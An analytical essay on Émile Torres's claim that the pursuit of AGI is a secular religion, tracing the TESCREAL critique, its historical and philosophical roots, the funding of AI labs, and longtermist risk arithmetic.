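# Émile Torres's argument that the pursuit of AGI is a secular religion

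## How Torres came to the argument

Émile P. Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. Torres argues that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) works like a religion. In this account, superintelligence takes the place of God, and the singularity, a coming technological break, brings salvation and immortality. Torres spent years inside the movements they now attack, then developed the argument with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as part of a wider criticism of Silicon Valley.

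AGI means an AI system that can match humans at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to build one. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Many AI safety researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because designing AI is intellectual work, so each generation of machines could design a better one. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict.

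### The seven ideologies

Torres and Gebru hold that seven overlapping ideologies lie behind the pursuit of AGI, and they join the initials into the acronym TESCREAL. Torres explained it to general readers in an online magazine column, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The letters follow the rough order in which the ideologies appeared:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle.
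- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in its politics and active from the late 1980s. It has since mostly dissolved into its successors.
- Singularitarianism adds that the singularity would be a good thing and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism looks further out, to humans who merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Its best-known advocate is Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI.
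- Rationalism, in this sense, is a community devoted to better reasoning. It grew up around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- Effective altruism tries to work out, often by calculating expected value, how a person can do the most good. Its first cause was global poverty.
- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. It is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

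Torres calls anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies a "TESCREAList." This definition is loose enough to include both Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop companies like OpenAI from building superintelligence. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan questions in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether such a broad label is informative.

### From the Rapture to existential risk

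Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical household where people often talked about the Rapture. Torres told the North Carolina newspaper INDY Week that the family's outlook was more or less dispensationalist. Dispensationalists expect the Rapture, when Jesus lifts living believers into the clouds, to be followed by seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist, the battle of Armageddon and then a thousand-year kingdom on earth. As a schoolchild, Torres feared that Bill Clinton was the Antichrist. Torres later became an atheist and began to study eschatology, the branch of doctrine about how the present world ends and what follows.

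Transhumanism put Torres off at first because they saw hints of religion in it. They joined anyway, and by their own account it filled "a religion-shaped hole", a phrase that appears in Religion News Service's May 2026 profile *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. In the 2010s Torres was an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank. According to an author's note at Truthout, a news site, they also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from advanced technology. Torres's subject was existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential.

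### *The End* and its test of evidence

In February 2016, Torres published *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* under the name Phil Torres. Most of the book surveys hazards. IEET's *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016) lists them, from nuclear weapons and synthetic biology to molecular manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) and superintelligence. The rest of the book concerns religion, which Torres included because writers on existential risk had said a great deal about weapons but almost nothing about who would want to use them to end the world.

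Torres's answer was apocalyptic believers. In *Existential Risks to Humanity*, an episode of Gilliland and Ivanova's podcast, Torres said that some of these believers expect the end soon and see themselves as helping to bring it about. Torres had in mind the Islamic State and, in a different way, American dispensationalists, whose support for Israel rests partly on the belief that the tribulation cannot begin without a Jewish state. Such groups had always existed, but Torres worried that the means of mass destruction were becoming easier to obtain. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare and dangerous to handle, whereas a microbe copies itself and a small laboratory may be enough to alter one.

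Torres also saw a danger that believers would ignore any catastrophe that wasn't part of their story. Torres gave the example of John Shimkus, a Republican congressman who took God's promise to Noah as a reason not to worry about global warming.

All this assumes a way to tell sound prophecies of doom from unsound ones. To explain theirs, Torres asked the podcast's listeners to picture two people on a street corner, both waving their arms and shouting that the end is near. The one with good evidence is merely alarmed, while the one relying on a revelation is an alarmist. Torres thinks belief should be the result of an inquiry, whereas religion makes it the starting point. Their test therefore depends only on the reasons for a forecast, not on how wild it sounds or how much it resembles the Book of Revelation.

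At the time, Torres favoured three remedies: colonies in space, guidance from a superintelligence (though this was also "perhaps the greatest existential risk"), and transhumanist redesign of the human mind to make people more rational. All three are now part of the utopia that Torres rejects.

### The 2016 interview

That same year, Torres came very close to their later argument, then turned away from it. In *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes*, a Religion Dispatches interview about the book, they described millenarianism, the expectation that a perfect age will soon arrive, often after a catastrophe, as ubiquitous in history. They traced it from Judaism, early Christianity and Islam through Marxism and Nazism to the "techno-rapture Singularitarianism" of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, and then to existential risk studies. Torres granted that the field's conclusions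 were in many ways "not dissimilar" to religious ones, and asked, unprompted, whether these were new stories or only an extension of the old ones.

Torres decided that the new thinking was "different in kind" because it was scientific and rested on evidence. The interviewer objected that people can observe evolution, while nobody has seen the hostile aliens on the book's list of threats. Torres replied that nobody sees quarks either, and that the relevant distinction is "entirely epistemological" and depends on whether there are good reasons to believe. They thought there were such reasons in the case of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. They found the evidence sufficient "to not dismiss it", although they admitted that some of the scenarios were quite speculative.

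The quark comparison is weaker than Torres made it sound. Physicists cannot see quarks, but they can test what the theory predicts. In 2016 the case for a dangerous superintelligence consisted almost entirely of arguments about what such a machine would do. Those arguments may have been good, but calling them "based on evidence" was an overstatement. Seven years later, Torres made much the same complaint about others.

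Torres was harder on Kurzweil, whose eschatology they found "pretty close to some Christian ideas". It divides cosmic history into epochs, with the singularity opening the fifth, and offers believers everlasting life. Torres recalled a passage in which Kurzweil, asked what happens to people who refuse nanotechnology or mind uploading, answers that they will get left behind. So in 2016 Torres saw hope for the singularity as close to religion, but considered the fear of superintelligence scientific.

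The interviewer called *The End* a primer in "secular eschatology", meaning the non-religious study of end times, which Torres practised. But in discussions of AGI as a faith, the same phrase means an end-of-the-world story that promises salvation or doom without a supernatural agent, and Torres now attacks stories of this kind.

### The break, and the Truthdig columns

In 2017 Torres published a book in defence of longtermism. By October 2021 they had turned against it. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), quotes their essay *Against longtermism*, where they call the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". The essay came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so the break was not a reaction to the AI boom. The boom did give Torres a bigger target, and they took it up in a run of columns:

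- 15 June 2023, the column on the acronym: the TESCREAL ideologies are a central reason why companies are trying to build AGI, alongside the profit motive.
- 30 June 2023, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*: nobody has given a plausible account of how AGI could kill everyone, and the ideologies behind the race are the more immediate threat.
- 23 August 2023, in the summary that Truthdig gives: history shows again and again that the march to utopia can leave destruction in its wake.
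- 14 December 2023, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*: accelerationists, who want AGI built fast, and longtermists, who urge caution, are having a "family dispute" over risk while sharing nearly the same vision of the future.
- 14 March 2024, *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*: companies whose own leaders say that AGI might kill everyone must show that their systems are safe or stop, whether or not those leaders are right.
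- 25 April 2025, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*: Silicon Valley houses a second "Armageddon Lobby", and its belief that digital beings will replace humanity is as serious a threat as thermonuclear war.
- 19 June 2025, *A Tale of Two Extinctions*: when these ideologues warn of extinction, they mean humanity dying out without successors, and many would accept the end of our species if posthumans took over.
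- 17 October 2025, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*: Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but wrong to want it built once it is safe, because nobody could ever control it.

In the column of 15 June 2023, Torres called only transhumanism "a new, secular religion". Torres argued that twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had provided, so they invented a faith in which people make their own heaven in this world. Later in the column, Torres extended the claim to the whole bundle, calling it "essentially, a 'religion' for atheists". This wider claim includes a method for choosing charities, which is less obviously a substitute religion than a movement that promises eternal life. In the 2026 Religion News Service profile, the wider claim has become the standard version,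 and Torres describes themself as an "ardent apostate".

### What Torres kept and what changed

Torres still uses much of the 2016 framework, focusing on the people behind the technology and fearing that those who believe the present world must give way to a better one might bring about the catastrophe themselves. In *The End*, these believers were jihadists and dispensationalists who might get hold of dangerous tools, while in the columns they are the executives and researchers building the tools. Torres applies to this new group the term "Armageddon Lobby", which some scholars use for the American Christians whose end-times beliefs shape policy in the Middle East.

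Torres has reversed their view on whether technology can be stopped. In 2016 they told Religion Dispatches that moratoria were "totally unfeasible" and compared humanity to a ship that has to go where the wind is blowing. In April 2025 they described the belief that technology cannot be stopped as part of Silicon Valley's creed, and by that October they wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Torres also once agreed with INDY Week's interviewer that a very unlikely disaster can be a significant risk if it is bad enough. By 30 June 2023 they had rejected such reasoning because they thought it could prove anything, including that nobody should sneeze in case it makes the universe explode.

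Torres's view of superintelligence has changed more than once. In 2016 they explained, with apparent agreement, how an indifferent machine might cover the earth in solar panels or take human bodies apart for their molecules. By June 2023 Torres, who had once found such arguments "somewhat convincing", was demanding extraordinary evidence and seeing none, and they were still sceptical in March 2024. In October 2025 they agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, though Torres did not think anyone was close to building one. Torres therefore regards the movement as a religion but disagrees with people who dismiss the danger as a religious delusion.

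That combination is easier to judge in parts. Torres makes the first two claims below outright and comes near the third in the October 2025 column, which opens with the dates Yudkowsky wrongly predicted for the singularity and for a nanotechnology disaster. Other critics make that third claim more bluntly. For example, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council sets the fears of AI doomers beside a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse.

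1. The project of building AGI resembles a religion.
2. This faith drives the race to build AGI and makes the race dangerous.
3. Forecasts about AGI, whether of paradise or of extinction, deserve suspicion because they come from such a faith.

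## What the AGI project shares with religion and what it does not

In an April 2025 Truthdig column, Torres likened cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to the religious promise of immortality. In a May 2026 interview with Religion News Service, Torres extended the comparison with Christianity to heaven, the Rapture, resurrection and the final judgment. There is support for this comparison in *God in the Machine*, where O'Gieblyn (2017) remembers reading Kurzweil's prediction that humans and their computers would be able to "change the nature of mortality in a post-biological future".

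| Christian idea | AI counterpart | Who has said what | Reported by | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | Superintelligence | Elon Musk: a "digital god". Sam Altman: "a magic intelligence in the sky" | Truthdig | Close in power and knowledge, otherwise loose |
| The Rapture | The singularity | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 2000: "a good thing", and people should help to make it happen | Religion News Service | Loose |
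| Eternal life | Mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer) | Altman: "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud" | Truthdig | Close |
| Resurrection | Cryonics and brain preservation | Altman signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a company that offered to preserve his brain for later copying | Truthdig | Close |
| Heaven | Space settlement and an end to suffering | Ben Goertzel: merging with technology will fulfil "most of the promises of religions" | Religion News Service | Close for the end of suffering, loose for space |
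| Final judgment | AI catastrophe | Yudkowsky: if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die | Religion News Service | Loose |

The AGI project most resembles religion in its promises about death, because the people who make them mean them literally. Altman expected uploading to become feasible within his lifetime and made arrangements in case he died first. Believers in uploading even face the old religious question of whether the person who comes back is the same one who died, which Torres doubts. Brennan told Religion News Service that Torres is entitled to think an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would not be Brennan, but objected to the contempt that came with the opinion.

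Superintelligence resembles God mostly in its power. It would not have created the world, and nobody could count on it to be good, which is why AI safety exists as a field. A better comparison is the golem, the clay creature of Jewish legend that people bring to life with sacred words. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this comparison in the 1960s, as Labowe-Stoll recounts in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*.

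The Rapture and the final judgment both separate the saved from everyone else, whereas the singularity or an AI catastrophe would happen to everyone. Kurzweil's remark about those who refuse the technology and stay behind resembles the Rapture. The closest parallel to damnation is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that tortures anyone who heard of it and didn't help to build it. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls this "AI hell" and ranks it above any AI church in size and influence. That ranking is a stretch, because Yudkowsky banned the topic from the forum and the thought experiment has no congregation.

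### Religion as a set of beliefs

Scholars define religion in two main ways. Some define it by what people believe, and usually require gods or some other supernatural power. Others define it by what the beliefs do for people, such as giving meaning, holding a community together and making death easier to face. Critics also call the pursuit of AGI religious because of where its ideas came from, which is a claim about history.

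A few AI religions exist, if religion is defined by the content of its beliefs. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and announced a revival in 2023 with, by his own count, a "couple thousand people". Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, the leading theologian of Mormon transhumanism, who considers the resurrection of the dead and the singularity "the same thing". But these groups are small, and none runs a leading AI company. Most of the people Torres writes about are atheists, so the claim has to be that their story resembles a religious one.

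Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made that case more carefully than anyone who compares individual features. He called the popular books of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and a few others "Apocalyptic AI", and found that they follow the plot of a Christian apocalypse. They divide the world into good and bad, though the bad side is now ignorance and weak bodies. They predict that a great change is coming soon, after which minds will live without bodies in a realm of unlimited knowledge. This plot describes the views of Kurzweil and Moravec very well, but it fits those of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen poorly if, as Brennan told Religion News Service, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did.

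Apocalyptic plots are also easy to find. The Social Science Research Council essay divides them into stages, and its example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If asteroid defence fits the pattern, fitting it isn't enough to make something a religion.

Even where the AI story resembles a religious one, it relies on natural mechanisms rather than miracles. Uploading requires that a mind be a pattern of activity that a computer can copy, and superintelligence requires that machines keep getting better at intellectual work. Either assumption could turn out to be false.

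How the AGI project ends also depends on what people do. Torres disputes this, arguing in Truthdig that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley treats technological progress as unstoppable. Torres cites Musk's remark that humanity increasingly looks like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is a small program whose only job is to start a bigger one), which does sound like destiny. Torres's other main example is the "Technological Completion Conjecture" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that humanity will obtain every important capability within reach if it doesn't effectively stop developing technology. That doesn't sound like destiny, because it leaves open that humanity might stop.

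The AGI project differs from Christianity in that many of its supposed faithful, including Yudkowsky, want to stop their god from being built. Christians can prepare for the Last Judgment, but they can't negotiate a treaty to prevent it. Torres has a partial answer. Yudkowsky objects to building superintelligence in the near future, but he also said on a podcast that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He added that this isn't the choice people face today. So he opposes one kind of god while hoping for another, which makes the difference from Christianity smaller but doesn't remove it.

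### What the beliefs do for people

The similarity in how the AGI project and religion function is harder to dismiss, partly because insiders have noticed it. Christianity Today's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that much of the excitement about AGI sometimes looked to him like "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Labowe-Stoll repeats a report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned an effigy of an "unaligned" AI (one that doesn't share human aims) at a company retreat.

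The AGI project also has a community, and that community has schisms. Brennan told Religion News Service about regular parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct. Epstein told the same reporter that such quarrels resemble those between denominations. Brennan partly agreed, saying that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran.

Epstein's explanation is that humans evolved religious patterns to cope with their anxieties about life, death and the future, so technologists who have given up God but still fear dying fall back on them. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge similarly theorized that religion supplies "compensators", beliefs that nobody can verify but that console people for what they can't have. Epstein concludes that people should accept that they are mortal, whereas Bainbridge, who is also a transhumanist, concluded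 that technology would give people what they had lacked and make the old religions obsolete.

Brennan replies to Torres that none of this is unusual. Atheists expect neither divine justice nor an afterlife, and Brennan points out that they have looked for meaning, purpose and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If a community that works together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". The manifesto is an awkward example because, as Brennan concedes in a footnote, its author was a religious humanist. Still, the reply works well for effective altruists who buy malaria nets. They get meaning and company from their cause, as members of a political party do, and we learn little by calling that a religion.

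Brennan's reply works less well for uploading and cryonics, because ordinary humanists try to improve life within its limits and don't usually expect to escape death. The reply therefore defends effective altruism better than it defends transhumanism, the ideology that Torres first called a religion.

No one in this debate has counted how many people working on AGI hold quasi-religious beliefs about it. The evidence consists of anecdotes about prominent people and one social scene in the Bay Area, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of the TESCREAL ideologies. Some engineers may have joined a laboratory for the salary and find no spiritual comfort in AGI.

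### Where the ideas came from

The historian David Noble argued that Western technology has had religious aims since the Middle Ages, a tradition he called "the religion of technology". He gave a major role in this history to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. The last would be a time of pure spiritual knowledge, and it was always expected soon. In Noble's account, craftsmen came to see their skills as a way to bring it about. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen treat AI as the latest stage of the history Noble described.

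Sigal Samuel brought this history to a wide audience in a 2023 essay for Vox. In a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), she writes that technologists offer eternal life in the cloud, a machine that judges with mathematical certainty, and an AGI that guarantees salvation if it goes well and means doom if it goes badly. She connects these hopes to how Christianity, particularly medieval Catholicism, regarded technological innovation. Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Religion* (2026) combines the historical claim with a functional one, tracing AI to both Western religious culture and universal human needs.

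Labowe-Stoll looks for the same inheritance in the lives of the founders. George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital computing, had a mystical experience at seventeen and believed that his mathematics would reveal the mind of God. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, scoffed at the soul but hoped that people would one day move into machines when their bodies wore out. Minsky is the better evidence because transhumanists still share his hope, whereas Boole's algebra works the same whatever its user believes. Labowe-Stoll is wrong that Alan Turing did not reject the "theological objection" to thinking machines. Turing wrote in his 1950 paper that he could not accept any part of it, and he answered in theological terms only for the sake of argument.

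Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account leaves out many strands in the history of AI that don't fit its story.

Even if the line of descent is sound, an older dispute between two German philosophers bears on what it would prove. Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern idea of progress is a secularised form of Jewish and Christian eschatology. As he read them, the Greeks and Romans saw history as a cycle of growth and decay. Judaism and Christianity replaced this cycle with a single story from creation to a final fulfilment, and Hegel, Marx and others later kept the story's direction without God.

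Hans Blumenberg rejected this in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). In Christianity, the end of the world breaks into history from outside, while progress grows out of what people are already doing. For most of their history, Christians had feared the end more than they hoped for it, which makes it an unlikely source of optimism. The idea of progress also had its own origins in the seventeenth century, when scientists learned to build on one another's work instead of deferring to Aristotle, and writers and artists decided that they could equal the ancients.

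Blumenberg still had to explain why Hegel and Marx sound so much like prophets, and he did so with the idea of "reoccupation". Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When they stopped believing the Christian answer, they kept asking the question, and philosophers expanded the modest idea of progress into a new answer that was not itself Christian.

Blumenberg also set a standard of proof for anyone who calls a modern idea secularised religion. According to Griffioen's *Contested Modernity* (2020), they must identify the thing taken, show that it rightfully belonged to Christianity, and show that the secular world took it without Christianity's help. Löwith complained that nobody could meet these conditions. Griffioen thinks Blumenberg's criticism is fair in itself but aimed at a straw man, since Löwith never claimed that Christian ancestry alone made modern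 ideas illegitimate.

If Löwith is right, the hope for AGI descends from Christianity, but so does nearly every other plan for a better future, from communism to economic growth. That descent would then be no reason to single out AGI. Blumenberg's view is more useful here because it separates Kurzweil's claim about technology, that machines may soon outdo people at research, from his story about the purpose of the cosmos, in which six epochs lead up to the moment when "the Universe Wakes Up". A person can accept the claim without the story, and only the story fills a role that religion used to fill.

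AGI doesn't fit Blumenberg's contrast perfectly. A superintelligence would come out of ordinary research, but once it existed it would act on humanity much as an outside power would. That puts the singularity closer to Christian eschatology than to the gradual progress Blumenberg was defending.

In Torres's own history of the movement, atheists invented a replacement for the faith they had lost. This is closer to Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation, in which new ideas fill a role that religious ones left empty, than to Löwith's view that the modern idea of progress is Christian eschatology in secular form. Torres's history therefore doesn't require the singularity to be a secularized version of the Rapture.

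### Van Geuns on "secular religion"

Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, accepts Torres's term but objects to how Torres uses it. In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame in August 2026, she writes that Torres means it to arouse suspicion, as if the AI world were only pretending to be secular. She thinks scholars of religion soon learn that an urge to rescue dupes usually obscures more than it reveals. She considers the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign that people nearby are making large claims on behalf of a better future.

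Her older example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton openly wanted science to take over religion's work. Van Geuns sees a similar handover in Altman's announcement of an "intelligence age". Altman thanks earlier generations for the "scaffolding" of human progress, as though their society had existed to support the next one. Van Geuns also means the handover literally, since AI companies train their models on what humanity has written and drawn, then sell access by subscription.

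Unlike the charge of disguised Christianity, this reading can be right even if nobody at OpenAI holds any religious beliefs. But it explains only the optimism. Van Geuns writes that those who proclaim the intelligence age are sure there is nothing to lose, yet Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

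## Whether a utopian faith drives the AGI race and makes it dangerous

Torres's second claim is that the TESCREAL ideologies started the race to build AGI and made it more dangerous. This could be true even if the ideologies aren't a religion. In a June 2023 column for Truthdig, Torres wrote that the ideologies were "no less integral" to the race than the profit motive. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, makes a stronger claim, that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

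### Founders and funders

Most of the evidence is in a paper that Gebru and Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the AGI movement had written, collected journalists' reports on who funded whom, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that transhumanists inherited the aim of producing superior beings from the eugenicists, and that AGI is the latest form of that aim. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and pay for the work, and they accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

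DeepMind, founded in 2010, is Torres's strongest example. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that one founder, Demis Hassabis, had attended many transhumanist conferences, and that another, Shane Legg, had received $100,000 from the Canadian arm of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which draws on the 2024 paper, Hassabis won Peter Thiel's backing as an investor at Thiel's mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Torres also stresses an early investment by Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. That link is weaker than it sounds, because Tallinn has said he missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

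Fear mattered as much as hope at OpenAI, and the people who warned most loudly about AGI helped to recruit some of those now building it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the default outcome of building a machine with the wrong goals is doom. It influenced both Musk and Thiel, who joined Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Altman has also cited Yudkowsky as a major reason for his interest in superintelligence.

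Anthropic took the most money from the movement. It raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021, and $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that people who thought this way had been a fringe she could avoid. Within a few years they were at the forefront of the field's funding.

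I find this fairly convincing as an account of how the companies began. In 2010 AGI was not a product and most researchers avoided talking about it, so somebody had to want it before it could make money.

This funding is weaker evidence about the size of the race today. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly put in in 2023. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was an investment, and a longtermist who buys shares may also want a profit.

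Founders still use the movement's language. Axios's *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". But grand language also attracts investors and staff, so it is a poor guide to what a founder believes.

### Doomers and accelerationists as one family

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within a week. Some commentators described the episode as a fight between cautious effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres replied in Truthdig that the two camps are about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies.

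They disagree most about risk. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", while Yudkowsky considers it almost certain if anyone builds AGI soon. They also give different reasons for wanting a vast future. Longtermists want to maximise value, such as total happiness. Verdon argues from physics that because the universe tends towards disorder, and life and economies hasten this by using up energy, civilisation should use as much energy as it can. Torres points out that this confuses what happens with what ought to happen.

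Accelerationists and doomers both want to settle space and capture the energy of whole stars, and neither group minds much whether the inhabitants are biological. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Some doomers acknowledge the similarity. When someone on Twitter asked for a word for people who are accelerationists about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute answered "doomer". The institute's original mission, in 2000, was to speed up the arrival of AI.

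Torres is right that the pursuit of AGI resembles a religion, but the resemblance explains less than they suggest. If the same ideology leads one person to build AGI and another to campaign for a ban, something else must account for the difference.

Brennan makes a related point by analogy. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in elections and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share, but the peasant couldn't infer from it what either party wants. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes such premises for a creed and treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as accepting them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

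Torres's loose definition of a TESCREAList invites this mistake, because conference appearances and investments can link a person to several ideologies. The June 2023 column also gives a stricter definition, under which a TESCREAList endorses most or all of the bundle. The causal claim needs something closer to that definition, because people act on their beliefs rather than their associations.

### Is it a conspiracy theory?

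The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh made a harsher criticism in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They say that Torres and Gebru use links between donors, institutes and universities to portray them as a single reactionary force, and leave out the progressive wing of each philosophy. Hughes, a democratic socialist, belongs to transhumanism's progressive wing, and he heads the think tank where Torres was once an affiliate scholar.

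In the interview with Sirius, Torres accepted part of this criticism and named Hughes as an example of the movement's variety. But Torres considers Hughes's influence minor beside Bostrom's, and says the acronym is meant to capture the movement's worst and now most powerful side. That is a reasonable answer. The charge of conspiracy also goes too far, because conspirators act in secret, and Torres and Gebru rely largely on published writings and reported investments.

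Hughes and Sennesh are right, though, that links between organisations are easy to collect. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. If a grant to an adviser's employer counts as funding for the company they advise, almost any two organisations in the field have a funding tie.

Lazar's objection that the TESCREAL story leaves out much of AI's history applies to the goal of building AGI. Researchers wanted human-level machines long before there was an organised transhumanist movement. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field already described machines performing the most advanced human thought. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this goal drew most researchers into AI for the field's first sixty years.

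In 2023, Torres argued that the ideologies motivate the race to AGI rather than AI research in general, which partly accommodates the objection. After early promises failed, many researchers turned to narrower problems. Goertzel helped revive the larger ambition with a 2007 book on AGI, a name that Legg had suggested to him. The transhumanists therefore didn't invent the goal, but they did a good deal to sustain it when it was unfashionable.

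### What profit and rivalry explain

Companies would want a machine that could do most office work even if nobody in Silicon Valley had heard of the singularity, because wages are among their largest costs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". After ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, every large technology company had a commercial reason to take an interest, with or without a utopian vision.

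Governments have their own reasons to pursue AGI. A state that expects AGI to decide future wars will want it before its enemies have it. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, and the physicists didn't need a utopian faith to work on it.

Rivalry also keeps the race going. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, as though one company will build it if another doesn't. An executive who believes this has a reason to hurry even if they don't expect a utopia and would prefer that everyone stopped. The race would probably continue even if every founder lost their faith. Torres's account therefore explains how the race started better than it explains why it continues.

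The same problem affects the more everyday dangers Gebru and Torres describe. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined job to test it against. Meta advertised its Galactica model for tasks including summarising papers and solving mathematical problems, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. This is a serious criticism of general-purpose AI, but it would apply equally to a company that cared only about money.

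### From an enormous good to any means

In Torres's account, believers hold that the future could contain an almost unlimited amount of good and that we ought to bring about as much good as possible. Torres argues that this makes the faith itself dangerous, because it implies that almost anything is permissible if it protects that future.

Bostrom supplied the best-known numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Now suppose that someone can reduce the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

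10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

By this calculation, a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect is worth 100 million lives. This version doesn't involve space travel or digital minds. Torres more often quotes Bostrom's version with 10^52 digital lives, a number so large that almost any reduction in risk outweighs the lives of everyone now alive.

Compare a case with no utopia in it. Assume a 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now living:

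0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths

The 5% is only an assumption, but anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to act, even if they care nothing for future generations. Saving 100 million of these expected lives would require cutting the risk by 1.25 percentage points. In Bostrom's calculation, a cut 1.25 million times smaller saves as many. Counting future people makes very remote chances matter. It also removes the limit on what a person might sacrifice, which is otherwise 8 billion lives.

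But reasoning from a large good to "any means" is dangerous because it lacks a rule against killing, not because the good is a utopia. Someone who only maximised expected lives would kill 300 million people to remove the 5% risk, even without counting future lives in space. A longtermist can accept a rule against killing. Bostrom himself called his principle of reducing existential risk a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends.

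The arithmetic also doesn't favour a race, because if billions of years are at stake, waiting a few decades to make AGI safe sacrifices very little. The accelerationists rely on a different argument about ends. Andreessen says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this is "a form of murder". This argument doesn't need a distant utopia either.

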